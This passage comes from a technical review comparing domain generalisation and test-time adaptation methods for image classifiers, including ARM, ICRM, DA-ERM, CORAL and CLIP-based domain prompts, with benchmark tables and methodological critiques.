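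Zhang and colleagues tested adaptation with fewer unlabelled images by letting them arrive one at a time. ARM-CML and ARM-BN, which had trained on batches of 50, came close to their full average and worst-domain accuracy after fewer than 10 images on rotated digits and fewer than 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C. The final version of the paper, which used training batches of 100 for Tiny ImageNet-C, reports fewer than 50 images for that dataset.

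Rotation is easy to estimate because a few digits usually show which way up they are. More specific information can require more samples. For example, two characters from the writer were not enough to settle whether the ambiguous character was a "2" or an "a". The number of samples a model needs therefore depends on how often the relevant evidence occurs.

### Training ARM on batches that mix domains

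Another way to test the role of context is to keep the network the same and change its training batches. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of ARM-CML and ARM-LL on batches drawn at random from the whole training set. The context network still receives 50 unlabelled images, but they no longer come from one domain, so their average contains little information about the domain of any particular image.

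On rotated digits, using random batches lowered ARM-CML's accuracy at the worst angle from 88.7% to 78.2%, compared with 74.3% for pooled training. The extra network therefore cannot explain most of ARM-CML's gain over pooled training. But random batches also remove ARM's equal sampling of angles. Equal sampling alone raised pooled training to 80.2%, so losing it could explain a good part of the 10.5-point drop.

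The comparison is cleaner on handwriting, because pooled training had an average accuracy of 80.1% whether or not writers were sampled equally. The table shows average accuracy on new writers, as reported in the same version of the paper. The mixed-batch counterpart of ARM-BN is ordinary batch-normalisation adaptation.

| Method | Each training batch from one writer | Training batches mix writers |
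|---|---|---|
| ARM-CML | 85.7% | 81.5% |
| ARM-BN | 85.7% | 81.1% |
| ARM-LL | 85.6% | 79.3% |

All three methods lose most or all of their lead over pooled training. This is good evidence that the gain on new writers comes from learning to use characters written by the same person. The final version of the paper has somewhat different accuracies but the same pattern, with ARM-CML falling from 86.4% to 81.6%.

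The results for corrupted photographs are much less stable. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing the batches lowered ARM-CML's average accuracy by 11 points in the earlier version and by 0.7 in the final one.

Training on mixed batches can also reduce accuracy, because the model does not see a context from a single domain until test time and may then predict poorly. In the final version, ARM-CML trained on mixed batches scored 63.5% at the worst angle, 11 points below pooled training. The full drop from ARM-CML's 88.0% therefore overstates how much context helps.

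### In-context risk minimisation with and without context

ICRM trains on every context length, including zero, which makes it easier to separate the effect of context from the rest of the method. Gupta and colleagues tested the same trained models with between 0 and 100 unlabelled images. They used the four problems from the ARM experiments and two other datasets, Camelyon17 and ImageNet-R. Camelyon17 contains small images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the validation data and a fifth supplies the test data. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and the test domains include origami.

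The table gives average accuracy (%) in the test domains. The last two columns split ICRM's advantage over pooled training into the part present without context and the part that 100 context images add.

| Dataset | Pooled training | ICRM, 0 images | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM, 100 images | Gain without context | Added by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New writers | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 | +9.1 |
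| Rotated digits | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 58.9 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 60.5 | −1.5 | +3.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.1 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 | +6.5 | +0.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | +23.4 | −1.2 |

ICRM has no advantage on the first three datasets until it receives context, but on the last three it has almost all of its advantage before receiving any.

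The benefit of unlabelled samples is clearest for new writers. Without these samples, ICRM does about as well as pooled training, as the theory predicts for an ideal model. With 100 unlabelled characters from the same writer, its error rate falls from 21.3% to 12.2%, and the first 25 provide most of this improvement. Accuracy on the writer for whom it does worst rises from 59.8% to 70.6%.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a version that receives the correct label of each context character. With 100 characters, its average accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 87.8% without labels. For the average writer, the model appears to learn nearly as much from unlabelled characters as from labelled ones. Labels helped more with the worst writer, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 74.9%. That writer may use some shapes in a way that the model cannot infer from unlabelled characters.

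Like ARM, ICRM gains much less from context if it trains on mixed contexts. A variant called ICRM-Mix, trained on sequences drawn from all writers, improved from 77.6% with no context to 80.9% with 100 characters from one writer. A linear classifier could still identify the training writer from its features about 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary ICRM. A network's features can therefore contain information about a domain that the network doesn't use well.

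These experiments do not separate the effect of a writer's style from the effect of the mix of characters in the writer's samples. A better test would replace the context with another writer's characters in the same proportions. Accuracy would stay high if the model was using the mix of characters and fall if it was using the handwriting.

On Camelyon17, ICRM was 23.4 points more accurate than pooled training before it received any images from the new hospital, and adding those images as context made it slightly less accurate. Its gain therefore did not come from test-time adaptation. The gain did not depend on grouping the training images by hospital either, since ICRM-Mix, which does not group them, did just as well and reached 92.9% accuracy without context.

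The pooled baseline's accuracy of 68.6% is also imprecise. Its standard error is 7.8 points over three repetitions, compared with 0.6 for ICRM, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller. The experiment used only one test hospital, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between hospitals.

### Controls for the architecture

ICRM adds a transformer to the image network, so its gain without context could come from the larger model. To check this, Gupta and colleagues trained ERM+, a baseline with ICRM's architecture that never receives context. ERM+ scored below ordinary pooled training on new writers (77.4%), Tiny ImageNet-C (29.7%) and Camelyon17 (50.1%), and only 0.4 points above it on CIFAR-10-C, so the transformer alone does not produce the gain.

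Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context helps the network learn features that ordinary training does not, and that these features remain useful without the context. ICRM-Mix fits this explanation if the helpful context consists of other images of the same or related classes, which a mixed sequence also contains. But the control on Camelyon17 is hard to interpret, because an accuracy of 50.1% on a two-class task suggests that ERM+ learned nothing that carried over to the new hospital. Its training or tuning could have failed.

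Frozen batch-normalisation layers may also affect the comparison between ICRM and the baselines. On the four datasets with larger images or more complex shifts (Camelyon17, Tiny ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-R), ICRM starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and keeps these layers frozen during training. Gupta and colleagues mention the freezing only for ICRM. If the baselines did not freeze the layers, their normalisation statistics on Camelyon17 would have adjusted to images from the training hospitals, while ICRM's would not. ICRM's gains without context all occur on datasets where it used frozen layers, although ImageNet-R, which is one of those datasets, shows no such gain.

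Recomputing the normalisation statistics on 100 images from the new hospital raised a pooled model's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 67.5% to 89.9%, close to ICRM's. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), batch-normalisation adaptation raised accuracy on this dataset by 24.9 points to 88.0%. Unlabelled images can therefore help an ordinary model a lot here, even though ICRM reaches a similar accuracy without them. The same adaptation did not help on RxRx1 (images of cells) or FMoW (satellite images). The paper suggests this is because the test domains are mixed, and the method works best when all test images share one systematic shift.

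ARM-CML did not benefit in this way. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy on Camelyon17 fell from 61.2% without context to 59.7% with 100 context images. The dataset has only three training hospitals, so a context network has few examples of how hospitals differ. But the number of domains cannot fully explain the result, because ARM-CML gained only 0.2 points from context on Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 56 training domains.

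A second control, ARM+, passes ARM's average context through the same kind of transformer as ICRM. On new writers, it reached 83.5% with 100 characters, compared with 84.6% for ARM-CML and 87.8% for ICRM. This supports the argument that individual samples are more useful than their average. The results on the other datasets are less informative because ARM+ evidently failed to train properly, scoring only 5.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C and 1.5% on ImageNet-R.

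### When adaptation destroys a working model

TENT recomputes the normalisation statistics and then makes the model's predictions more confident. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 67.9% without adaptation to 89.4% with 100 images. On Tiny ImageNet-C, it reduced accuracy from 31.7% to 1.6% with 25 images and 2.1% with 100. Guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%.

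Recomputing the statistics alone gave almost the same results, 1.7% with 25 images and 2.1% with 100, so making predictions more confident is not the main cause of this collapse. Blending the recomputed statistics with the training statistics, which helped with small samples in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, gave only 2.4% with 100 images. All three methods also collapsed on ImageNet-R, from 58.9% to between 13% and 15%.

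A shortage of samples cannot explain the collapse either. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed normalisation statistics from batches of 50 images on Tiny ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from 41.4% to 42.8%. The collapse is therefore more likely to come from how Gupta and colleagues trained or normalised their baseline models than from a general weakness of adaptation. ICRM's 37-point lead over TENT on this dataset is weak evidence about the value of context, particularly since ICRM scores 38.3% there without any context.

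## Results on multi-domain benchmarks

A new method can appear to beat pooled training because nobody tuned the pooled model properly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite to rule this out. Earlier papers had used different networks, data splits and tuning procedures, and some did not report how they chose their settings. DomainBed runs every method with the same code, the same tuning budget and, except on the digit datasets, the same pretrained ResNet-50.

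Two of its seven datasets are artificial variants of MNIST, with rotated or coloured digits. The other five contain ordinary images:

| Dataset | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 5 |
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 10 |
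| DomainNet | Six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings | 345 |

DomainBed uses leave-one-domain-out testing. For each method and held-out domain, it tries 20 random hyperparameter combinations and keeps one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their standard errors include variation from the hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 58,000 models.

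Pooled training averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets. The best of the 13 specialised methods, CORAL, averaged 67.5%, and most of the others scored below pooled training. On four datasets with published results, pooled training averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best earlier method on each. This comparison somewhat favours pooled training, because some of the earlier methods used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Switching pooled training from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised its average on the five ordinary image datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%, a larger gain than any specialised method achieved.

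Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's best-known conclusion is that no method beats pooled training by more than one point on average, but their published results contain an exception. When they chose settings by holding out training domains, CORAL averaged 65.0% and pooled training 63.2%. They report that no improvement over pooled training was statistically significant, but a test with only three repetitions can easily miss a difference of this size.

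Later studies mostly find that the baseline is hard to beat. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) start from the finding that well-tuned pooled training can outperform most specialised methods, and try to improve that baseline. Results from 2026 are more mixed. On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues lost accuracy when they aligned all the training domains but gained accuracy when they aligned only some of them. Li, Deng and colleagues, also on PACS, beat pooled training by 5.4 points. However, their pooled baseline scored only 78.0%, close to DomainBed's 79.1% with the smaller ResNet-18, so the gain may not carry over to a baseline of 85%.

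### The rule for choosing settings

DomainBed reports every result under three rules for choosing settings. With PACS and sketches as the hidden domain, they work as follows:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons, and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those images.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on two of the three styles, measures accuracy on the third, and repeats this for each style. It picks the settings with the highest average and retrains on all three.
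- **Test-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods, since a real user has no such labels.

The table gives average accuracy (%) over the five ordinary image datasets in the published version of DomainBed. Two of the methods, MTL and ARM, use unlabelled test images. MTL is a neural-network version of marginal transfer learning, which gives the classifier an average embedding of the domain. ARM here is ARM-CML, the version with a learned context vector.

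| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 63.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| CORAL | 64.6 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| MTL | 62.9 | 62.3 | 64.8 |
| ARM | 61.7 | 60.1 | 63.1 |

Changing the model-selection rule shifts the average accuracy of pooled training by up to 3.4 points, while CORAL never beats pooled training by more than 1.8 points. The rule has a larger effect on single datasets. Depending on the rule, pooled training scores 46.1%, 41.4% or 53.0% on Terra Incognita, and 85.5%, 83.0% or 86.7% on PACS.

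Leave-one-domain-out validation probably scores lower partly because these datasets have so few domains, even though it should suit the problem by favouring settings that work in unfamiliar domains. On PACS, it selects settings using models trained on two styles, whereas the final model trains on three. It also averages over only three validation domains, which differ greatly from one another.

Dubey and colleagues used leave-one-domain-out validation and found that DA-ERM scored 84.1% on PACS, 0.9 points above their pooled baseline's 83.2%. Tables based on training-domain validation can give a higher score for pooled training, such as 85.5%, but comparing DA-ERM's score with that one would be misleading because the validation methods differ.

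The same model-selection rule can give different results in different versions of the code. The average scores of all eight baselines in Dubey and colleagues' comparison match, to within about 0.2 points, the leave-one-domain-out results in the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed, from July 2020. In that version, pooled training averages 62.9% over the five datasets. In the published version it averages 61.6%, mainly because accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 46.2% to 41.4%. This 1.3-point drop is about as large as DA-ERM's advantage over pooled training. MMD's accuracy on DomainNet fell even more, from 39.3% to 23.4%, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so at least one of the three repetitions probably failed.

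### DA-ERM, CORAL and the two combined

The table shows accuracy (%) in unseen domains, as Dubey and colleagues report it. Each result is an average over eight trials.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 76.7 | 83.2 | 67.2 | 41.1 | 46.2 | 62.9 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 76.9 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 35.7 | 43.8 | 61.2 ± 0.8 |
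| MMD | 76.1 | 83.1 | 67.3 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 62.2 ± 0.6 |
| CORAL | 77.3 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 42.1 | 47.7 | 63.8 ± 0.3 |
| DA-ERM | 78.0 | 84.1 | 67.9 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 64.1 ± 0.8 |
| DA-MMD | 78.6 | 84.4 | 68.2 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 64.5 ± 0.5 |
| DA-CORAL | 78.5 | 84.5 | 68.9 | 43.9 | 48.1 | 64.7 ± 0.6 |

DA-ERM averages 1.2 points more than pooled training. If the errors on the two averages are independent standard errors, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1.0$, so the averages alone do not establish a gain. The individual datasets are better evidence, because DA-ERM scores higher on all five, by 0.7 to 2.5 points. This would happen about one time in 32 if the two methods were equally good. The clearest gain is on DomainNet, where the 2.5-point difference is about three times its error.

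The difference between DA-ERM and CORAL is much smaller. DA-ERM leads by 0.3 points on average, well within the errors, and CORAL is ahead on Office-Home (68.6% against 67.9%) and Terra Incognita (47.7% against 47.3%). These results do not support the general claim that adapting to a domain works better than removing domain information.

CORAL also reaches similar accuracy with less information. DA-ERM computes its embedding from up to 200 unlabelled images, which Dubey and colleagues draw from the test set they use to score it. The baselines use only the image they are classifying. This difference is legitimate because DA-ERM is designed for users who have such images, but a user who has none could choose CORAL and expect similar accuracy. A fairer baseline for DA-ERM would be a pooled model that also uses these images, for example to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.

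DA-CORAL, which combines the domain prototype with the CORAL penalty, has the best average. An example with MMD shows how a prototype and a penalty can complement each other. Suppose a feature averages 0 in one domain and 5 in another only because the lighting differs. Under MMD alone, the image network has to remove the effect of the lighting without knowing the domain's usual lighting. In DA-MMD, the hidden layer also receives the prototype, so it can learn to subtract 5 in the second domain and nothing in the first, a correction that the penalty encourages.

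The gains from CORAL and from the prototype nearly add up. CORAL improves on pooled training by 0.9 points and DA-ERM by 1.2, a sum of 2.1, and DA-CORAL, which combines them, improves on it by 1.8. DA-CORAL beats plain CORAL on all five datasets, as DA-MMD does plain MMD. MMD gains the most from the prototype, 2.3 points on average, partly because it starts below pooled training. On DomainNet alone, the prototype raises MMD's accuracy from 38.7% to 43.3%. The evidence for adding CORAL to DA-ERM is weaker, because CORAL adds only 0.6 points and the averages have errors of 0.6 and 0.8.

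### Marginal transfer learning and ARM in DomainBed

Access to unlabelled test images does not by itself produce a gain. MTL is the method in DomainBed most like DA-ERM. On the five image datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that it scored 0.4 points below pooled training under training-domain validation and 0.7 points above it under leave-one-domain-out validation. Over all seven datasets, MTL averaged 66.2% under the first validation method and 63.5% under the second, compared with 66.6% and 63.2% for pooled training. DA-ERM's gain of 1.2 points is larger, but it comes from a different set of runs. Part of the difference may also come from DA-ERM's separate training stage, which teaches the embedding network to distinguish domains.

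ARM does worse, averaging 66.1% and 62.2% across the seven datasets. On the five image datasets, it is about 1.5 points below pooled training under both rules. Most of this gap comes from DomainNet, where ARM scores 35.5% and pooled training 40.9% under training-domain validation. This is a large reversal from the results on new writers, where ARM-CML was well ahead of pooled training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to DomainBed's datasets, which have only three to six domains each and so offer little practice in adapting. They also argue that the relation between image and label is more stable in DomainBed, which leaves less to adapt to.

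They point to Colored MNIST as the exception. Its images are labelled by whether the digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A fixed rule that relies on colour does well in the first two domains and very badly in the third.

Unlabelled images can reveal which kind of domain a model is in. If the errors in shape and colour are independent, colour and shape agree in

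$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$$

of images in the first domain. The same calculation gives 65% in the second and 30% in the third. A model that recognises the digits can therefore see that the colours have switched, and reverse its rule for them. In principle this would give 90% accuracy in the third domain, compared with 75% for a model that ignores colour.

On Colored MNIST, ARM averages 56.2% under training-domain validation, compared with 51.5% for pooled training and at most 52.1% for any other method. This lead depends on the validation method. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, ARM scores 36.8% and pooled training 36.7%. When test labels are used to choose the settings, ARM reaches 63.2% and IRM 67.7%. All these scores are far below what the unlabelled images would allow. One obstacle is that when the third domain is hidden, the model trains only on domains where colour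 and label mostly agree, so the training data contain no example of the reversal it needs to learn.

### Why PACS and Office-Home leave little to gain

In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that, outside Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about how to label them. If so, unlabelled samples cannot, in theory, improve on an ideal classifier. Müller and colleagues tested their two necessary criteria on PACS and Office-Home: whether a set of samples identifies the domain better than a single image does, and whether knowing the domain improves the prediction.

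On PACS, with art paintings held out, a classifier identified the domain 99.7% of the time from one image and 100% of the time from five. The three remaining styles, photographs, cartoons and sketches, are also easy to tell apart by eye. An ordinary classifier can therefore already infer the domain from the image it is classifying, so the context set adds almost nothing. Giving the classifier the correct domain label did not help either.

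Office-Home fails for a different reason. With product pictures held out, one image identified the domain 86.2% of the time and a context set of four raised this to 98.5%, so the samples do add information about the domain. But a classifier that received the true domain label was no more accurate than one that did not. (The paper's text swaps the two criteria for Office-Home, but its figure and accuracies agree with each other.)

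Müller and colleagues ran these tests on fixed features from CLIP, a large pretrained model, which they say make the task considerably easier. A weaker network, such as the ResNet-50 in DA-ERM, may still benefit from information about the domain. But DA-ERM's gains on Office-Home (0.7 points) and PACS (0.9 points) are its smallest on the five benchmarks, as one would expect from these tests.

Some of the test domains are also not very new to the model. All the ordinary image experiments in DomainBed start from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and pooled training reaches 97.2% on the photographs in PACS without using any of them. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argues that pretraining on labelled images leaks information about the test domain, most clearly where that domain resembles ImageNet. Every method in the comparison has this advantage,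 so it favours none of them, but it leaves them all less room to improve. Zhu (2022), in *Localized Adversarial Domain*, observes that on some DomainBed datasets pooled training is about as accurate in new domains as in the training domains, so there is hardly any loss to recover on those datasets.

### Clusters in place of domains

Thomas and colleagues' clustering method, which replaces the domain prototype with the centre of the nearest cluster of training images, does at least as well as DA-ERM. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, it averaged 64.9% on the five benchmarks, with an error of 0.7, compared with 64.1% for DA-ERM and 62.9% for pooled training.

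Most of the clustering method's lead over DA-ERM comes from PACS, where it scored 87.0% and DA-ERM 84.1%. On the other four datasets, the two methods differ by about 0.3 points on average. The clustering method uses no context set, so even a tie would show that an improvement of one or two points on these benchmarks is possible without any information about the new domain beyond the image itself. DA-ERM may achieve its gain differently, but its benchmark scores alone cannot show that the gain comes from the unlabelled samples.

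Thomas and colleagues checked whether the choice of cluster matters, using four of the datasets.

| What the classifier receives besides the image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled training) | 68.0% |
| Centre of a random cluster | 67.1% |
| Nearest centre, using all feature directions | 68.5% |
| Nearest centre, without the directions that mostly separate classes | 69.4% |

Using a random centre lowers accuracy below that of pooled training, so the extra inputs alone do not explain the gain. About two thirds of the improvement depends on leaving out the class-separating directions. Average accuracy on PACS and VLCS rose as the number of clusters per class increased to eight, then fell. Thomas and colleagues attribute the fall to noisier centres.

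The clustering method's advantage over pooled training shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.7 when both use SWAD, a stronger training procedure. SWAD averages a network's weights over part of its training, using validation data to decide which part. With it, pooled training reaches 66.5% and the clustering method 67.2%. On Office-Home, the clustering method with SWAD is slightly behind (69.4% against 69.8%). SWAD improves pooled training by 3.6 points, three times as much as DA-ERM does.

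Better pretraining increases the gain from clustering. On the same four datasets, Thomas and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with three sets of pretrained weights. The gain was about 1.4 points with ImageNet weights, 2.1 with weights Microsoft trained on four visual tasks, and 2.0 with weights Facebook trained on over a billion images. (The paper gives the last figure as 2.4, but its individual results average to 2.0.) They suggest that richer features contain more information about domains for the clusters to capture.

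### Photographs from 62 countries

Few people need a classifier that learns from sketches and works on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do better to label a few, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains. Dubey and colleagues make the same criticism and built Geo-YFCC partly in response to it.

The researchers started from a collection of 100 million photographs uploaded to Flickr, many with coordinates and tags. They used the coordinates to identify each image's country. To label the images, they searched the tags for the names of about 4,000 object categories, leaving out those their network had already learned from ImageNet. They dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 matching images and kept at most 20,000 from any one country. The resulting dataset has 1,147,059 images in 1,261 classes from 62 countries.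 They split the countries at random into 40 for training, 7 for validation and 15 for testing.

The countries in Geo-YFCC differ both in what people photograph and in what the same thing looks like. This makes it a better test of domain embeddings than PACS, since a country's other photographs can show which classes are common there. The data are also noisy, because users choose the tags, which may not name the main object in the picture.

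Another reason accuracy on Geo-YFCC is low is that many images have several matching tags, and Dubey and colleagues include a separate copy of the image for each one. This produces 1,809,832 labelled examples, or about 1.58 per image. A model that gives one answer per image can be right on only one copy of each image. If the test images have as many tags as the rest, even a perfect classifier would score about 63%.

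The table shows how often the model's top prediction for a new image was correct, then how often the correct class was among its top five.

| Method | Training countries | New countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 28.5% / 56.3% | 22.4% / 48.2% |
| CORAL | 25.5% / 51.2% | 21.8% / 46.4% |
| MMD | 25.4% / 50.9% | 21.8% / 46.2% |
| DA-ERM | 28.3% / 55.8% | 23.4% / 49.1% |

Pooled training scores about six points lower in new countries than in familiar ones, and DA-ERM recovers one of those points. This gain is several times larger than the error from the choice of test images. It is less clear how much the gain would vary with different countries, because there are 15 test countries and no separate result for each.

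CORAL and MMD have a smaller accuracy gap between training and new countries than the other two methods, but only because their accuracy in the training countries is about three points lower. They are also slightly less accurate than pooled training in new countries, as one would expect when class frequencies differ between countries.

The penalty weight also matters. Both methods become pooled training as the weight approaches zero, so a fine enough search should find a setting that does about as well as the baseline. Dubey and colleagues searched between 0 and 1.5 and report results for a weight of 1. A smaller weight might have closed the gap. They could not get DANN or its class-conditional version to work at this scale, because adversarial training needs more careful tuning than was practical on a dataset of this size. That is a practical reason to use DA-ERM on a large dataset, since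 its second stage is ordinary training with an extra input.

The clustering method again does as well as DA-ERM without using the country. In their own runs, Thomas and colleagues report 23.4% for clustering in new countries, 23.5% for DA-ERM and 22.5% for pooled training. They used one cluster per class, so the classifier chose among 1,261 centres based on the image it was classifying. This result is harder to dismiss than those on PACS, because in Geo-YFCC a country's other photographs contain information that a single photograph lacks. Either DA-ERM makes little use of that information, or the clusters provide a different benefit of about the same size. Giving a classifier both the nearest cluster centre and the country's prototype would help to decide between these explanations, because the two gains should add up only if the second is correct.

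Information about where an image comes from also helps other methods for geographic shift. D3G needs the location to measure the distance between countries, and batch-normalisation adaptation may have failed on FMoW's satellite images because the test domains were mixed. DA-ERM can compute a separate prototype for each country in Geo-YFCC only because every photograph has a known location.

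## Studies with large pretrained models

The benchmark results for DA-ERM come from ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP was pretrained on much more varied data, 400 million images with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can therefore classify an image without further training, which is called zero-shot classification, by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", has the vector closest to the image's.

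Fine-tuning can undo some of CLIP's advantage. Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024) report in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* that zero-shot CLIP averages 57.1% on DomainNet, while the same model scores only 44.4% after pooled training of all its weights. A method that keeps CLIP frozen can therefore beat pooled training by almost 13 points without any information about the domain, so measuring what a domain embedding adds requires a comparison with a frozen model that has no embedding.

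### Domain prompts for a frozen CLIP model

The visual domain prompt generator (VDPG) of Chi and colleagues turns 16 unlabelled images into a "domain prompt", a small set of vectors rather than text. VDPG trains three parts on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder: a bank of learned vectors shared by all domains, a generator that makes the prompt, and a guidance module that uses the prompt to classify images.

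Let $B$ be the bank and $E(x_i)$ the CLIP features of unlabelled image $i$, with one vector for each patch of the image. The prompt is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(B W_Q)\,(E(x_i) W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{h}}\right) E(x_i) W_V$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned and $h$ is their output dimension. Each bank vector determines which patches to collect features from, and the formula averages the results over the images. One vector might learn to pick out the sky, for example, and another the outlines of objects. The guidance module then uses further attention layers to combine the prompt with the features of each image to classify.

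VDPG's training resembles ARM's. Each step makes a prompt from some of one domain's images and computes the label loss on other images from that domain. A second loss pulls together prompts from the same domain and pushes apart prompts from different domains, much as the prototypical loss does in DA-ERM.

VDPG depends heavily on the quality of CLIP's features. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs in which each camera is a domain, its macro F1 score is 46.5 with the large ViT-L/14 version of CLIP but only 30.1 with the smaller ViT-B/16. (Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every species equal weight.) *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces L2C, which uses a small side network that learns directly from the images. L2C adds this network's output to CLIP's features, with less weight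 where the two overlap, and also adjusts the text vectors for the class names.

L2C uses 16 unlabelled images too, but does not process them separately. It joins the patches of all the images into one sequence, with a learned "domain token" in front, and the side network's attention layers gather information from the whole sequence into this token. The token, $\tilde D$, then retrieves knowledge about the training domains from a small learned memory with keys $K$ and values $V$. The prompt contains both:

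$$P = \big[\,\text{softmax}(K\tilde D^\top)\cdot V,\;\; \tilde D\,\big]$$

The table shows results in new domains. For FMoW's satellite images, the main score is accuracy in the worst case.

| Model | DomainNet, average accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 57.1 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| ViT-B/16, VDPG | 59.8 | 30.1 | 37.8 |
| ViT-B/16, L2C | 61.2 | 35.2 | 40.9 |
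| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 63.8 | 1.0 | 13.3 |
| ViT-L/14, VDPG | 65.2 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| ViT-L/14, L2C | 67.4 | 48.6 | 46.7 |

Zero-shot CLIP is a poor baseline for VDPG and L2C on iWildCam and FMoW, because both methods also learn from labelled training images. A linear classifier on frozen ViT-L/14 features already scores 38.7 on iWildCam.

### What the 16 images contribute

Chi and colleagues built VDPG up in stages on iWildCam, which gives a better estimate of the prompt's effect.

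| Version of VDPG, ViT-L/14 | Macro F1, new cameras |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen CLIP | 38.7 |
| Guidance module without a prompt | 39.6 |
| With prompt, training batches mix cameras | 32.4 |
| With prompt, each training step uses one camera | 43.6 |
| With the two extra losses | 45.5 |
| With additional unlabelled training images | 46.5 |

Training on one camera at a time improves the score by 11.2 points over mixed batches, but this overstates the value of the prompt, because the model trained on mixed batches does worse than one with no prompt. Compared with the guidance module alone, the prompt adds 4.0 points, or 6.9 with all the later improvements. Some of this gain could come from the change in how often each camera appears in training, since equal sampling alone also helped pooled training on rotated digits. Training a version without a prompt on the same batches would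 show how much the prompt itself contributes.

Replacing the prompt in the finished model with zeros lowers its score from 46.5 to 37.1, and replacing it with random values lowers the score to 24.5. The random values evidently mislead the model, and even zeros are unlike its training inputs, which always included a prompt. In a more informative test, Chi and colleagues replaced the prompts for two test cameras with those of other cameras. Performance fell further when the substitute was less similar to the original. This is evidence that the prompt conveys how one camera differs from another, though two cameras are a small sample.

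In L2C, the domain prompt accounts for only a small part of the improvement over zero-shot CLIP.

| Version of L2C, ViT-B/16 | DomainNet, infographics | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst case | FMoW, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 48.2 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| Side network and text changes, no prompt | 51.7 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 53.8 |
| With prompt, mixed batches | 51.5 | 32.8 | 36.0 | 52.8 |
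| With prompt, single-domain batches | 52.1 | 35.2 | 40.9 | 54.8 |

On iWildCam, the full method gains 25.5 points over zero-shot CLIP, compared with 23.5 without a prompt. The prompt and its associated training therefore add 2.0 points, compared with 0.4 on infographics and 1.0 on FMoW's average accuracy. The improvement is much larger only in FMoW's worst case, at 4.9 points. The same reservation about sampling applies to these figures.

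How L2C combines the 16 images also matters. When Chi and colleagues averaged the images' information instead of processing the images jointly, average accuracy on FMoW fell from 54.8% to 52.8%, a point below the version with no prompt. This fits Gupta and colleagues' argument that averaging discards useful information. But accuracy was even lower, about 50.5%, with only one half of the prompt, either the token or the retrieved knowledge, so an incomplete or badly made prompt can be worse than none.

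CoOp, which learns the text around each class name and uses no domain prompt, averages 58.8% on DomainNet with ViT-B/16. Adding entropy minimisation at test time raises this to 60.6%, above VDPG (59.8%) and almost as high as L2C (61.2%). However, this combination needs gradients through CLIP. VDPG and L2C need only CLIP's outputs, which is an advantage when a company offers access to a model but not to its weights.

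### Vectors computed from a single image

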